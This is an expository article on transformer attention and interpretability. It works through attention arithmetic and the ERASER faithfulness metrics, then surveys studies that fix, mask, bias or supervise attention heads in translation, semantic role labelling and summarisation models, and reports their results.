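# Building readable attention patterns into transformers so that they explain their own predictions

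## How attention works and what counts as an explanation

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items into a prediction. The items, called tokens, are words and pieces of words in text, or small patches in an image. Most current language models are transformers. Training sets the values of billions of numbers in these models, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from those numbers.

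At many points in its computation, a transformer produces a table of weights that determines how much each token draws on every other token. These tables look readable. Some researchers train a model freely and inspect the tables afterwards. Others constrain the tables by writing some of them in advance, forbidding certain connections, training the weights to match human-marked evidence, or pushing most of the weights to zero. They hope these constraints will let a person see what the model uses before it gives its answer.

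### One attention head, step by step

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system. Its central operation, scaled dot-product attention, starts with a list of vectors, one for each position in the input. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors per position, called the query, key and value. The mathematical monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as the information a position seeks, the key as the information it offers, and the value as the content that moves. These descriptions are useful for remembering the terms, but training adjusts all three matrices to do well on the final task, so a query need not match a question that a person would recognise.

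To work out what position i reads, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products). It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query. These scaled scores are the attention logits. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit in the row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive weights that sum to one. Finally the head multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the products. For all positions at once, with one row per position in Q, K and V:

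Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The softmax term is the attention matrix. Its row i holds the weights with which position i reads from every position.

The division by √d_k keeps training stable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The original model had 64 entries per query, so unscaled scores would typically have a magnitude of around 8. With scores that large, softmax puts almost all the weight on one position, and the gradients that drive learning nearly vanish. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled dot products did worse in larger models.

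For example, in the input "not good at all", the row for "good" might have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four positions. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 12.11, gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Real value vectors have dozens of entries, but this example uses one number per word: −3 for "not", 2 for "good", and 0 for the other two. The head's output at "good" is then 0.61 × (−3) + 0.22 × 2, or about −1.4.

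If a mask stops "good" from reading from "not", the head sets that logit to −∞, whose exponential is 0, and the weights become 0, 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The output changes sign, to about 1.15. The weight that "not" lost is shared among the remaining positions in proportion to the weights they already had, so a mask also changes weights it did not target. With this kind of masking, the model still computes the weights that the mask permits, whereas fixing replaces the computed weights with a predefined matrix. Vaswani and colleagues masked their decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, so that no position could read from later ones. Language models that generate text one token at a time use the same mask, called a causal mask.

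A large weight does not guarantee a large contribution. If the value at "all" were 30 instead of 0, its weight of 0.08 in the unmasked row would contribute about 2.5, which is larger in magnitude than the contribution from "not", whose weight is 0.61. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) argues against interpreting attention weights alone for this reason, and describes measures that account for the length of the weighted vectors.

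### From many heads to one prediction

Each layer of a transformer runs several heads in parallel. The original model had eight heads per layer and six layers in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, so the encoder produced 48 attention matrices for each sentence. Vaswani and colleagues described the heads' outputs as joined end to end and multiplied by one more learned matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to letting each head work independently and add its output to a running total. A researcher can therefore replace one head's attention matrix without disturbing the other heads in the same layer, although every later layer will receive a different input.

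That running total is the residual stream. At each position it begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds to it. After the attention heads have added their outputs, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. In the original design it consists of two linear maps with a cut-off at zero between them: FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Leaving out the normalisation steps that keep the vectors at a manageable scale, a layer comes down to two additions:

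x_mid = x + (sum of the head outputs)

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

After the last layer of a language model, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum with one term per attention head, one per feed-forward network and one for the original embedding, which involves no attention.

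An attention matrix explains only part of a prediction, even when every entry is legible. As Elhage and colleagues stress, which positions a head reads from is separate from what information it moves, and the matrix records only the positions. It also omits the feed-forward networks, which may do much of the computation. The positions themselves become harder to interpret with depth. By the second layer, the vector at "good" no longer represents that word alone, because the first layer has already mixed some of "not" into it. A strong connection to that position in layer two could carry information from either word.

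### Explanations from inside the model and from outside

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) divides explanations by where they come from. A self-explaining model produces its explanation along with its prediction, using information from the prediction process. A post-hoc explanation requires a further operation after the model has predicted. The survey's standard post-hoc example is LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model may approximate the original's behaviour on similar inputs while working in an entirely different way, which raises doubts about how well it represents the original.

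Attention falls on the self-explaining side of this division. Of the 50 papers in the 2020 survey, 35 explained individual predictions through self-explaining methods and 11 through post-hoc methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), however, describes post-hoc methods as the typical source of explanations that highlight parts of the input. These methods are convenient because they work on a finished model without retraining. Building the explanation into the model loses that convenience and may also reduce accuracy.

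Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list several names for the built-in approach, including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". In their scheme, attention assigns each input feature a non-negative coefficient, and the coefficients sum to one. A stricter variant allows only coefficients of 0 and 1, so the model keeps a fixed number of features and drops the rest. They caution that building such coefficients into a network does not make them meaningful, since they may encode spurious correlations or interactions among features.

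Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, which researchers had assumed was inherently interpretable before other work cast doubt on that assumption. They want explanations from such models to face the same tests as post-hoc explanations.

### Four meanings of "before the prediction"

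An explanation can come before a prediction in several ways, and they differ a good deal in what a reader learns.

Some attention patterns are the same for every input. If a head always attends to the previous position, anyone can write out its attention matrix for a ten-token sentence without knowing the sentence. A causal mask fixes only part of the pattern, by determining in advance which weights are zero but not the values of the others. Such patterns help explain how information moves through a model in general. They cannot on their own explain why the model classified one film review as negative and another as positive, because the pattern is the same for both.

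Other patterns depend on the input but not on the model. One example is a predicate, a yes-or-no rule about a pair of positions, such as "these two tokens are the same word". Given the rule and a sentence, a person could work out by hand which connections are permitted, without running the network.

An ordinary attention matrix is "before" in a much weaker sense. The model computes it during the forward pass, the single run from input to output, before reaching the output layer. Nobody can know the weights until the model has run that far, and at that point the later layers have yet to run.

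Another approach selects the evidence in one step and predicts from that selection in a separate second step. In a well-known 2016 model by Lei and colleagues, one component marks each word as kept or dropped, and another predicts from the kept words only. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classes such methods as explain-then-predict, provided that the prediction depends solely on the explanation. It classes chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out reasoning steps and then an answer, as predict-and-explain, because the answer can also draw on the original input.

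That classification seems right, and it also applies to attention. Whether the predictor can still access information that the explanation leaves out matters more than the order of events. Even with a strict selection step, the reader learns which words the predictor received but not why the selector chose them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because it would lead the judge to trust the model without good reason.

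A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would always misrepresent the model's reasoning. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

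Human judgement therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. If people already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-marked evidence is especially misleading when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should show bad evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as either present or absent, because any readable explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

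### The ERASER measures

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures both qualities. The benchmark contains seven text datasets, including film reviews, factual claims and reports of medical trials, in which people have marked rationales. A rationale is the part of an input that a person or a model marks as the evidence for a label.

Two of the measures concern faithfulness, and both work by erasing text. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j on the full input x, and let r be the model's rationale. Then:

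comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r alone)_j

Suppose a model calls a film review negative with probability 0.90. Deleting the rationale lowers the probability to 0.35, and keeping only the rationale gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because higher comprehensiveness is better and lower sufficiency is better, although its name suggests the opposite. If deleting the rationale had raised the probability to 0.95, comprehensiveness would be −0.05, which is odd for words that are supposed to be the reason for the prediction.

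A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a review might contain both "dull" and "tedious", either of which is enough for the model to call it negative. A rationale of "dull" alone would score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "tedious" still supports the prediction after "dull" is removed.

Attention weights are graded scores, so they do not pick out a definite set of words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore rank the words by score and keep as many as the average human rationale in the dataset contains, or they erase the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the changes in probability. Before applying either procedure to a transformer, researchers must reduce its dozens of attention matrices to one score per word, and the result will depend on how they do it.

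Jacovi and Goldberg note that erasure tests assume different words contribute independently to a prediction, but in "not good" the effect of "good" depends on "not". DeYoung and colleagues also don't retrain the model on the shortened texts, so some of the change in probability may occur because these texts are unlike the ones it was trained on.

Plausibility is easier to measure. Token F1 compares the individual words the model selected with those people marked. Precision is the share of the model's words that people also marked, recall is the share of the words people marked that the model also selected, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). IoU F1 compares whole spans. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number they cover together (intersection over union, or IoU), counts a match if the result exceeds 0.5, and computes F1 from the matches.

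Suppose people marked words 3 to 6 of a review and the model marked words 4 to 7. The spans share three words and together cover five, so the IoU is 0.6, which is above the 0.5 threshold and counts as a match. IoU F1 is 1 and token F1 is 0.75. If the model also marks word 8, the IoU drops to exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold. IoU F1 then falls to 0, while token F1 falls only to 0.67. A large gap between two methods on IoU F1 can therefore come from small differences in where their spans end.

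DeYoung and colleagues' baselines show why agreement with human rationales cannot replace a test of faithfulness. They trained classifiers with a single attention layer near the output and scored each word by several methods, including attention weight and LIME. Attention weights agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, on all seven. On the fact-checking dataset, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for randomly ranked words. The attention layer was unconstrained, so these results are not evidence against constrained attention.

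Anyone who constrains an attention matrix therefore has to check whether the model still predicts as accurately as it did without the constraint, and whether it actually relies on the pattern to make its predictions. Unchanged accuracy can even be a reason to doubt that it does. If a researcher overwrites a head's matrix and accuracy stays the same, the new pattern may be serving the same function as the old one, or the model may never have needed that head because other heads and the residual stream carry the same information.

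## Replacing attention heads with patterns chosen in advance

A researcher who wants an attention head to follow a chosen pattern can replace its weights, change its logits, or train it toward the pattern without changing how it computes attention. The choice determines how much a person can know about the head before running the model.

### Four ways to put a pattern into a head

Fixing is the most direct. The researcher discards the queries and keys and supplies a matrix P in place of the computed weights:

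head output = P V

A person now knows every weight in advance. Training still sets the values V, so it still decides what information moves along the connections.

Masking keeps the queries and keys but adds a matrix M to the logits:

head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + M) V

M_ij is 0 where position i may read from position j and −∞ where it may not, as in the causal mask.

A soft bias has the same form, with a matrix B of ordinary finite numbers:

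head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + B) V

Adding b to a logit multiplies its exponential by e^b, so the bias encourages or discourages a connection without fixing its final weight. In the earlier example, "good" had logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the words of "not good at all", which gave "not" a weight of 0.61. A bias of −2 on "not" changes the logits to 0, 1, 0 and 0 and lowers that weight to 0.17. But if the original logit for "not" had been 8, the same bias would have left it with a weight of 0.99. A reader who knows B can therefore tell which connections it encourages or discourages, but much less about the resulting attention weights.

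Structural supervision changes the training objective and leaves the formula for the head as it was. If t(i) is the position that i ought to read from, the researcher adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = task loss − λ Σᵢ log A[i, t(i)]

Here A is the head's attention matrix and λ scales the penalty. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty for a position is 0.51 if the head gives the target a weight of 0.6, and 0.11 if the weight is 0.9. After training, nothing forces the head to attend to the target, so it can attend elsewhere on a new sentence.

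### Positional patterns in translation models

By 2020, several groups had found that many heads in trained translation models mostly read from the previous token, the next token or the end of the sentence. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) asked whether a model needs to learn such simple patterns from millions of sentences or a person can write them in by hand.

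One variant of the original transformer uses attention patterns chosen in advance for seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Three of these heads put all their weight on a single token: the current one, the previous one or the next one. Two more cover the wider context on the left and on the right. The remaining two spread their weight over the whole sentence, one with more weight toward the end and the other with more toward the start.

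The heads that spread their weight use cubes. In the left-context head, position i gives position j this weight, counting positions from 0:

(j + 1)³ / Σₖ (k + 1)³, for j and k from 0 to i − 2

Position 5 therefore attends to positions 0 to 3. The cubes are 1, 8, 27 and 64, which add up to 100, so the weights are 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. Position 3, the nearest in range, gets most of the weight. Position 4 gets none because the previous-token head already covers it.

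The eighth encoder head remained learnable, as did the whole decoder, including the cross-attention heads that give it access to the encoded source sentence.

The usual score for translations is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Raganato and colleagues reported these scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers:

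| Encoder heads in each layer | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |
| 1 learned, no others | 23.87 | 30.17 | 28.67 | 25.03 |

The German models were trained on 2.9 million sentence pairs, and fixing seven heads caused only small losses that were not statistically significant. The Vietnamese models were trained on only 133,000 pairs, and fixing heads improved their translations, by 3 points when translating into English. A plausible reason is that the smaller dataset was not enough for the model to learn patterns that a person could specify by hand.

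With 11.5 million German–English pairs, the fixed model scored 26.52 against 26.75 into German and 33.50 against 34.10 into English. Raganato and colleagues describe this as no degradation. The gap into English is small but slightly wider than with less data, which fits the idea that fixing attention patterns helps most when data is scarce.

The bottom row of the table shows that the fixed heads help. A model with only one learned head did worse in all four columns than the models with fixed patterns. To find out which of the seven patterns were responsible, Raganato and colleagues disabled one head at a time across all encoder layers of the trained model. For English–German, disabling the previous-token head lowered the score by 3.05 BLEU, the next-token head by 2.08, the left-context head by 1.42 and the learned head by 0.58. Disabling either the current-token head or the start-of-sentence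 head raised the score very slightly.

Some heads with easily readable patterns were unnecessary, so readability did not indicate importance here. The effect of removing a head also depends on when it is removed. Switching off the learned head after training lowered the score by 0.58, but a model trained from the start with a fixed pattern in its place scored as well as the model with the learned head. During training, the rest of the network can adapt to what a head does or doesn't do.

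Overall BLEU can hide a specific weakness, so Raganato and colleagues also tested word-sense disambiguation, the choice between meanings of an ambiguous word. They gave the model a correct translation and one with the wrong sense, and counted how often it scored the correct one higher. With a single decoder layer, fixing seven encoder heads lowered accuracy on one test set from 80.4 to 79.3 per cent, and switching off the one remaining learned head as well lowered it to 76.1. With six decoder layers, fixing seven heads raised accuracy slightly, from 83.1 to 83.4 per cent, but also switching off the learned head lowered it to 81.6. The ordering was the same on a second test set. Fixing the encoder heads therefore weakened disambiguation somewhat, but a deep decoder or the learned head could make up for it.

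A few months later, *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) fixed the decoder's self-attention too. Each fixed head's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. From the centre outwards, the weights are about 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. On a small English–German dataset, this model scored 30.3 BLEU, against 30.0 for an ordinary transformer. On larger datasets it did worse than the ordinary transformer, scoring 26.3 against 26.8 for English–German and 39.1 against 40.3 for English–French.

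They then fixed the cross-attention as well. Position i in the decoder does not correspond to position i in the source, so they multiplied i by the average ratio of source length to target length and centred the bell curves there. The small English–German model's score fell from 30.3 to 21.1, and the English–Japanese score fell from 20.7 to 10.6. Proportional losses were largest for English–Japanese, whose word orders differ greatly. Restoring one learned cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer, brought the English–German score back to 28.2.

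This limits what positional patterns can explain. Readers of a translation would most like to know which source words produced a given target word. Cross-attention carries that information, but its patterns could not be chosen in advance. The fixed self-attention patterns do not depend on the words of the sentence.

Fixing the attention patterns also seems to have shifted some computation to the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. You et al. trained models without these networks, using four encoder and four decoder layers. Removing the networks lowered the ordinary transformer's score by 1.8 BLEU and that of the model with fixed self-attention by 3.2. They conclude that the feed-forward networks had been compensating for the reduced flexibility of fixed attention. If that is right, the model with the more readable attention matrices did more of its computation outside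 what those matrices show.

Some errors also became more common. On a test of whether the model prefers a correct German translation to one with the negation "nicht" deleted, accuracy was 94.0 per cent for the ordinary transformer, 91.4 with fixed self-attention and 83.2 with all attention fixed. The fixed models fell further behind on subject-verb agreement as the distance between subject and verb grew, as one would expect from heads that attend only to nearby words.

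### Training a head to follow the grammar

An attention pattern based on grammar can vary from sentence to sentence and still be recognisable to a person. In a dependency parse, every word except the main one has a parent, the word it grammatically depends on. In "the doctor examined the patient", the parent of both "doctor" and "patient" is "examined". The parse can be written directly as an attention matrix, with one row per word and the weight in each row on that word's parent.

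Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, had already done this before the work on fixed positions. Their model, LISA, labels who did what to whom in a sentence. In one layer they replaced an ordinary head with one that scores pairs of words using an extra learned matrix U:

A_parse = softmax(Q U Kᵀ)

They treated the weight A_parse[t, q] as the model's probability that q is the parent of t, and added a penalty for missing the true parent, as in the supervision formula above. The main word of the sentence counts as its own parent. They did not supervise the other heads' attention.

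Two details make LISA more informative than a head with an extra training target. During training, the later layers received the correct human-annotated parse instead of the head's prediction, so they learned to work from correct trees. At test time, a user can turn the supervised head into a fixed one by replacing A_parse with the output of any other parser, without retraining.

The scores are F1, which balances precision and recall, for labelled roles. On news text, the model without syntax scored 83.72 and LISA with its own parses scored 83.61, so the supervised head alone did not improve the score. With parses from a stronger external parser, LISA reached 84.99. On out-of-domain text, the scores in the same order were 71.51, 71.91 and 74.66. Part of the gain from the external parser may come from better word representations, because that parser used vectors from a pretrained language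 model called ELMo and these versions of LISA did not. When Strubell and colleagues gave ELMo vectors to all the models, the news scores were closer together, at 86.09, 86.55 and 86.90.

They also measured what parsing errors do. They divided development sentences by whether each parser got the whole sentence right, and averaged the F1 scores within each group:

| Completely correct parse from | Share of sentences | No syntax | LISA's own parse | External parse | Human parse |
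|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parsers | 26% | 79.29 | 79.51 | 79.03 | 79.61 |
| External parser only | 12% | 75.14 | 74.33 | 76.96 | 78.38 |
| LISA only | 4% | 75.97 | 79.69 | 77.73 | 81.41 |
| Neither | 56% | 75.08 | 75.00 | 76.52 | 80.47 |

Swapping the external parser's parse into the head raised F1 by 2.6 points where only the parser was right and lowered it by 2.0 points where only LISA was right. The rest of the model stayed the same, so the later layers must be using what this head supplies. This is better evidence than an unchanged accuracy score because it shows that changing the pattern changes the output.

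Small differences in the table may not mean much. Human parses scored 1.4 points higher than the external ones even on sentences where the external parser was supposedly completely correct, though identical trees should give nearly identical results. The human parses' lead of almost 4 points in the bottom row is harder to dismiss. That row covers the sentences that neither parser got fully right, which make up more than half of the total.

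If LISA picks the wrong word as a parent and the later layers rely on that choice, the attention matrix is still an accurate account of the model because it shows a mistake the model made. A person could spot and correct the mistake, and the human parses show that such corrections tend to help. However, the matrix doesn't show how the model gets from the tree to a role. Both "doctor" and "patient" point to "examined", and the head's weights don't explain why one becomes the agent and the other the person examined.

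### Discourse trees as fixed matrices

The same idea also works for whole documents. In *Do We Really Need That Many Parameters In Transformer For Extractive Summarization?*, Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2020) built a model that summarises news articles by selecting passages. They used each article's discourse tree to fix the model's attention. The tree comes from Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a document into clause-like units, joins related units into larger spans, and marks each span as more central (a nucleus) or less central (a satellite).

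A frozen language model, BERT, first turned each unit into a vector. The layers above it passed information between units using weights derived from the tree. The researchers tried different ways to convert a tree into weights. One connected each unit only to the unit it depends on. Another counted the levels of the tree at which two units belong to the same span, then scaled each row to sum to one.

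To illustrate the counting method, suppose a tree joins units 1 and 2, then joins that pair to unit 3. All three units share a span at the top level, but only units 1 and 2 share one at the level below. Counting shared spans gives unit 1 a row of 2, 2 and 1, which normalizes to weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Units that are close in the tree therefore give each other more weight. A third version doubled the count for spans marked as a nucleus.

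With the standard layer sizes and clause-like units, a model with one ordinary learned head scored 40.92 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The counting method scored 40.80, the version with doubled nuclei 40.76 and the single-connection version 40.43. The tree-based heads need no queries or keys, so the counting model had half as many attention parameters as the learned one, yet it scored almost as well.

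Xiao and colleagues also ran two controls, which weaken the case that the discourse tree captures nearly everything the learned head was doing. A model in which each unit could read only from itself scored 39.89, so all of the communication between units was worth about 1 point. A model with a random matrix, fixed before training and the same for every article, scored 40.36. The random matrix contained no information about the article, yet it recovered 0.47 of the 1.03 points that communication added, compared with 0.91 for the counting method.

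The tree seems to contribute something beyond mixing the units together, but the margin is under half a point and varies with the model's configuration. With larger attention dimensions and smaller feed-forward networks, the counting method scored 40.28 on the same task, compared with 40.21 for no communication and 40.18 for random weights. The nucleus version kept its advantage, scoring 40.70. When the model selected whole sentences, both versions outperformed the random matrix in both settings.

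Errors in the trees add further uncertainty. The parser that produced them scored 86.0 F1 on its standard test set for finding the right spans and 72.4 for telling nucleus from satellite. Xiao and colleagues did not test how those errors affected the summaries, and the news articles had no human-made trees to check against. Because the researchers fixed the weights, the matrix is still an exact record of where the head attends, but it could be wrong about a fair number of the connections within the article.

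A follow-up, *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (2021), recovered discourse trees from the attention matrices of summarisation models trained without them, and found that this information is typically in a single head. That makes the tree a more reasonable choice of pattern, since models tend to learn something similar without being given it. The finding does not establish whether a model depends on that head.

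### Random and constant matrices

The random matrix in the summarisation study came from Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, a broader attempt to find out how much transformers need weights computed from queries and keys. In one version, each self-attention head has a matrix of random numbers R, which is the same for every input:

head output = softmax(R) V

R can stay at its random starting values or change during training. On English–German translation, an ordinary transformer scored 27.67 BLEU, a model with trained matrices scored 27.27, and one with untrained matrices scored 23.89. Nobody chose the untrained pattern and it has no meaning, but the model still produced usable translations. As in the work on positional patterns, cross-attention mattered more, and Tay and colleagues could not replace it with simpler variants in most cases.

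The losses were larger on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where the average score fell from 83.5 with ordinary attention to 75.1 with trained random matrices. Sentiment classification fell only from 92.2 to 91.2, but one test of whether a sentence follows from another fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Tay and colleagues point out that tasks like the second put both sentences into one input, so self-attention has to compare them. A matrix that is the same for all inputs cannot match a word in one sentence with a related word in the other.

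Testing only on sentiment would have made almost any pattern look adequate, which matters for anyone who wants to show that a readable pattern preserves accuracy.

In the same work, Tay and colleagues also tested a soft bias by adding R to the ordinary logits, with learned weights for the two parts. This model scored 28.47 BLEU on English–German translation and 84.1 on GLUE, both above the standard model. This kind of intervention easily preserves accuracy because the model can still compute attention from the input. For the same reason, we can infer little from R about where a head attends on a given input.

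Researchers later took the idea further, mostly for speed. FNet (2021) replaced attention with a fixed mathematical transform, and gMLP (2021) and FLASH (2022) used learned matrices that do not depend on the input. Tay and colleagues noted in an updated version of their paper that MLP-Mixer, a 2021 image model, works much like their random matrices.

All of these models were trained with their constraint in place. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested models that had already learned to use ordinary attention. Their method, PAPA, averages each head's attention matrix over a set of texts and replaces the head's computed weights with that average on every input. It leaves the rest of the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors.

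Across six pretrained models and six tasks, replacing every attention matrix lowered performance by an average of 8 per cent relative to the original. Replacing only the half of the heads that depended least on the input made little difference, and a few scores improved. In about 90 per cent of RoBERTa's averaged matrices, the pattern was diagonal, meaning that each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours. This fits the earlier success of hand-written positional heads.

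Scores differ widely between tasks, which the average does not show. These are the scores for the smaller of two RoBERTa models. The distance-based matrix is a hand-written pattern that puts most weight on the current token and less on more distant tokens. The zero matrix removes attention.

| Attention matrices | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
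| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Average of the head's own | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Distance-based | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The model keeps most of its sentiment score with no attention at all, so sentiment is a weak test of any attention pattern. Named entity recognition is a better test, because the model scores 0.57 without attention and 0.89 with the averaged matrices. Constant patterns therefore provide most of the benefit of attention on that task. When the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, using the averaged matrices lowers its score by about a third.

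The distance-based matrix resembles the positional patterns that worked well in translation, but here it is hardly better than removing attention, except on named entities. The translation models were trained with their fixed patterns from the start, whereas RoBERTa's other components had been trained with particular heads and could not adjust to the replacements. A fixed pattern may therefore preserve accuracy after training in large part because the rest of the network learned to use it.

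Hassid and colleagues also found that better-performing models lost more performance when their attention was frozen. They take this as a sign that stronger models make more use of attention weights that depend on the input. The trend is suggestive at best because they tested only six models, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to current language models, which are far larger and more capable than the models in these experiments.

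A model can therefore stay accurate with a fixed pattern for reasons unrelated to what the pattern means. The head may have been doing nothing useful, like the current-token head in the translation models. The feed-forward networks or the decoder may have taken over its work. Or the model may have needed some exchange of information between positions, but the specific pattern of exchange may have mattered little, as the random matrix in the summariser suggests.

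To test whether a chosen pattern helps because of its content, researchers can change the pattern while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Removing the head from the trained model shows whether the model uses it. Training with a random matrix shows how much any mixing would have achieved. For patterns that depend on the input, a more demanding test is to give each article the discourse tree of a different article of the same length, so that the weights have a realistic structure but the wrong content. If a summariser did equally well with these weights, it could not be relying on how its own article is organised. Xiao and colleagues did not run this test, so their half-point advantage over random weights could come partly from the general shape of discourse trees, such as their tendency to connect neighbouring units.

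## Finding patterns in a trained model and writing them back into it

Raganato and colleagues wrote positional patterns into their translation models because other researchers had noticed such patterns in trained ones. In *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made finding the patterns part of the method. A person examines the attention matrices of a model trained for a particular task and writes explicit rules describing what its important heads do. The researchers then build those rules into a new model or back into the original one.

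They tried this with two models built on BERT. BERTSum summarises a news article by deciding whether each sentence belongs in the summary. Cross-Segment BERT divides a document by topic. It takes a possible boundary, with up to 128 tokens of text on either side, and decides whether the topic changes there.

### From 144 attention matrices to a few rules

BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every article, which is too many to read. Li and colleagues first ranked the heads by how much the model's loss on validation data seemed to depend on them. Switching off each head in turn would be slow, so they adapted an estimate that needs only gradients. If w is one of a head's parameters and g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to it, then setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly

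L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −g w

For a parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, the predicted change is a rise of 0.1. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and a head's importance score combines the estimates for all of its parameters. Leaving out the higher-order terms saves a lot of computation. But a first-order estimate is only reliable for small changes, and removing a whole head is a large one, so the ranking is best treated as a guide to which heads to examine.

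The researchers then took the three highest-ranked heads in each layer, 36 in all. Using *T3-Vis* (2021), a visual tool some of them had built, one person examined the heads' attention weights on five randomly chosen validation examples per task. This person looked at fewer than half the tokens in each example and finished each task in under an hour.

A pattern counted as interpretable only if they could state it as a predicate on pairs of tokens. Three kinds turned up in both models:

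- Matching token: a token reads mainly from places where the same token occurs. In one article, "photo" attended mostly to the other appearances of "photo".
- Same sentence: a token reads from its own sentence. In the segmentation model, the equivalent heads stay on one side of the possible boundary.
- Previous or next token: a token reads from the position just before it or just after it.

Five examples could easily mislead, so the next step measures each rule on the whole validation set. Li and colleagues call the measure global relevance. For a predicate P and a head h,

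GR(P, h) = (1/|X|) Σₓ (1/|x|) Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j] · 1_P(xᵢ, xⱼ)

X is the set of validation texts, |x| is the number of tokens in text x, and A is the head's attention matrix for that text. The term 1_P is 1 when the rule holds for the pair and 0 otherwise. Each row of A sums to one, so global relevance is the average share of a token's attention that goes to positions the rule selects.

Suppose a head produces this matrix for the four tokens "home sweet home again":

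| Reading from → | home | sweet | home | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| sweet | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| home | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| again | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the matching-token rule, Li and colleagues count only tokens that occur at least twice, so "sweet" and "again" contribute nothing. The two rows for "home" contribute 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6, which gives 0.40 when divided by the four tokens. For the previous-token rule, the weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 add up to 0.8, which gives 0.20. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.25 and 0.19 on the two rules. This head therefore attends to matching tokens more than an even spread would, and to the previous token about as much.

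The example also shows a weakness in the matching rule as written. A token always matches itself, so 0.5 of the 1.6 comes from the two "home" tokens attending to their own positions. A head in which every token attended only to itself would score 0.50, the highest score possible for this sentence, without connecting one "home" to the other.

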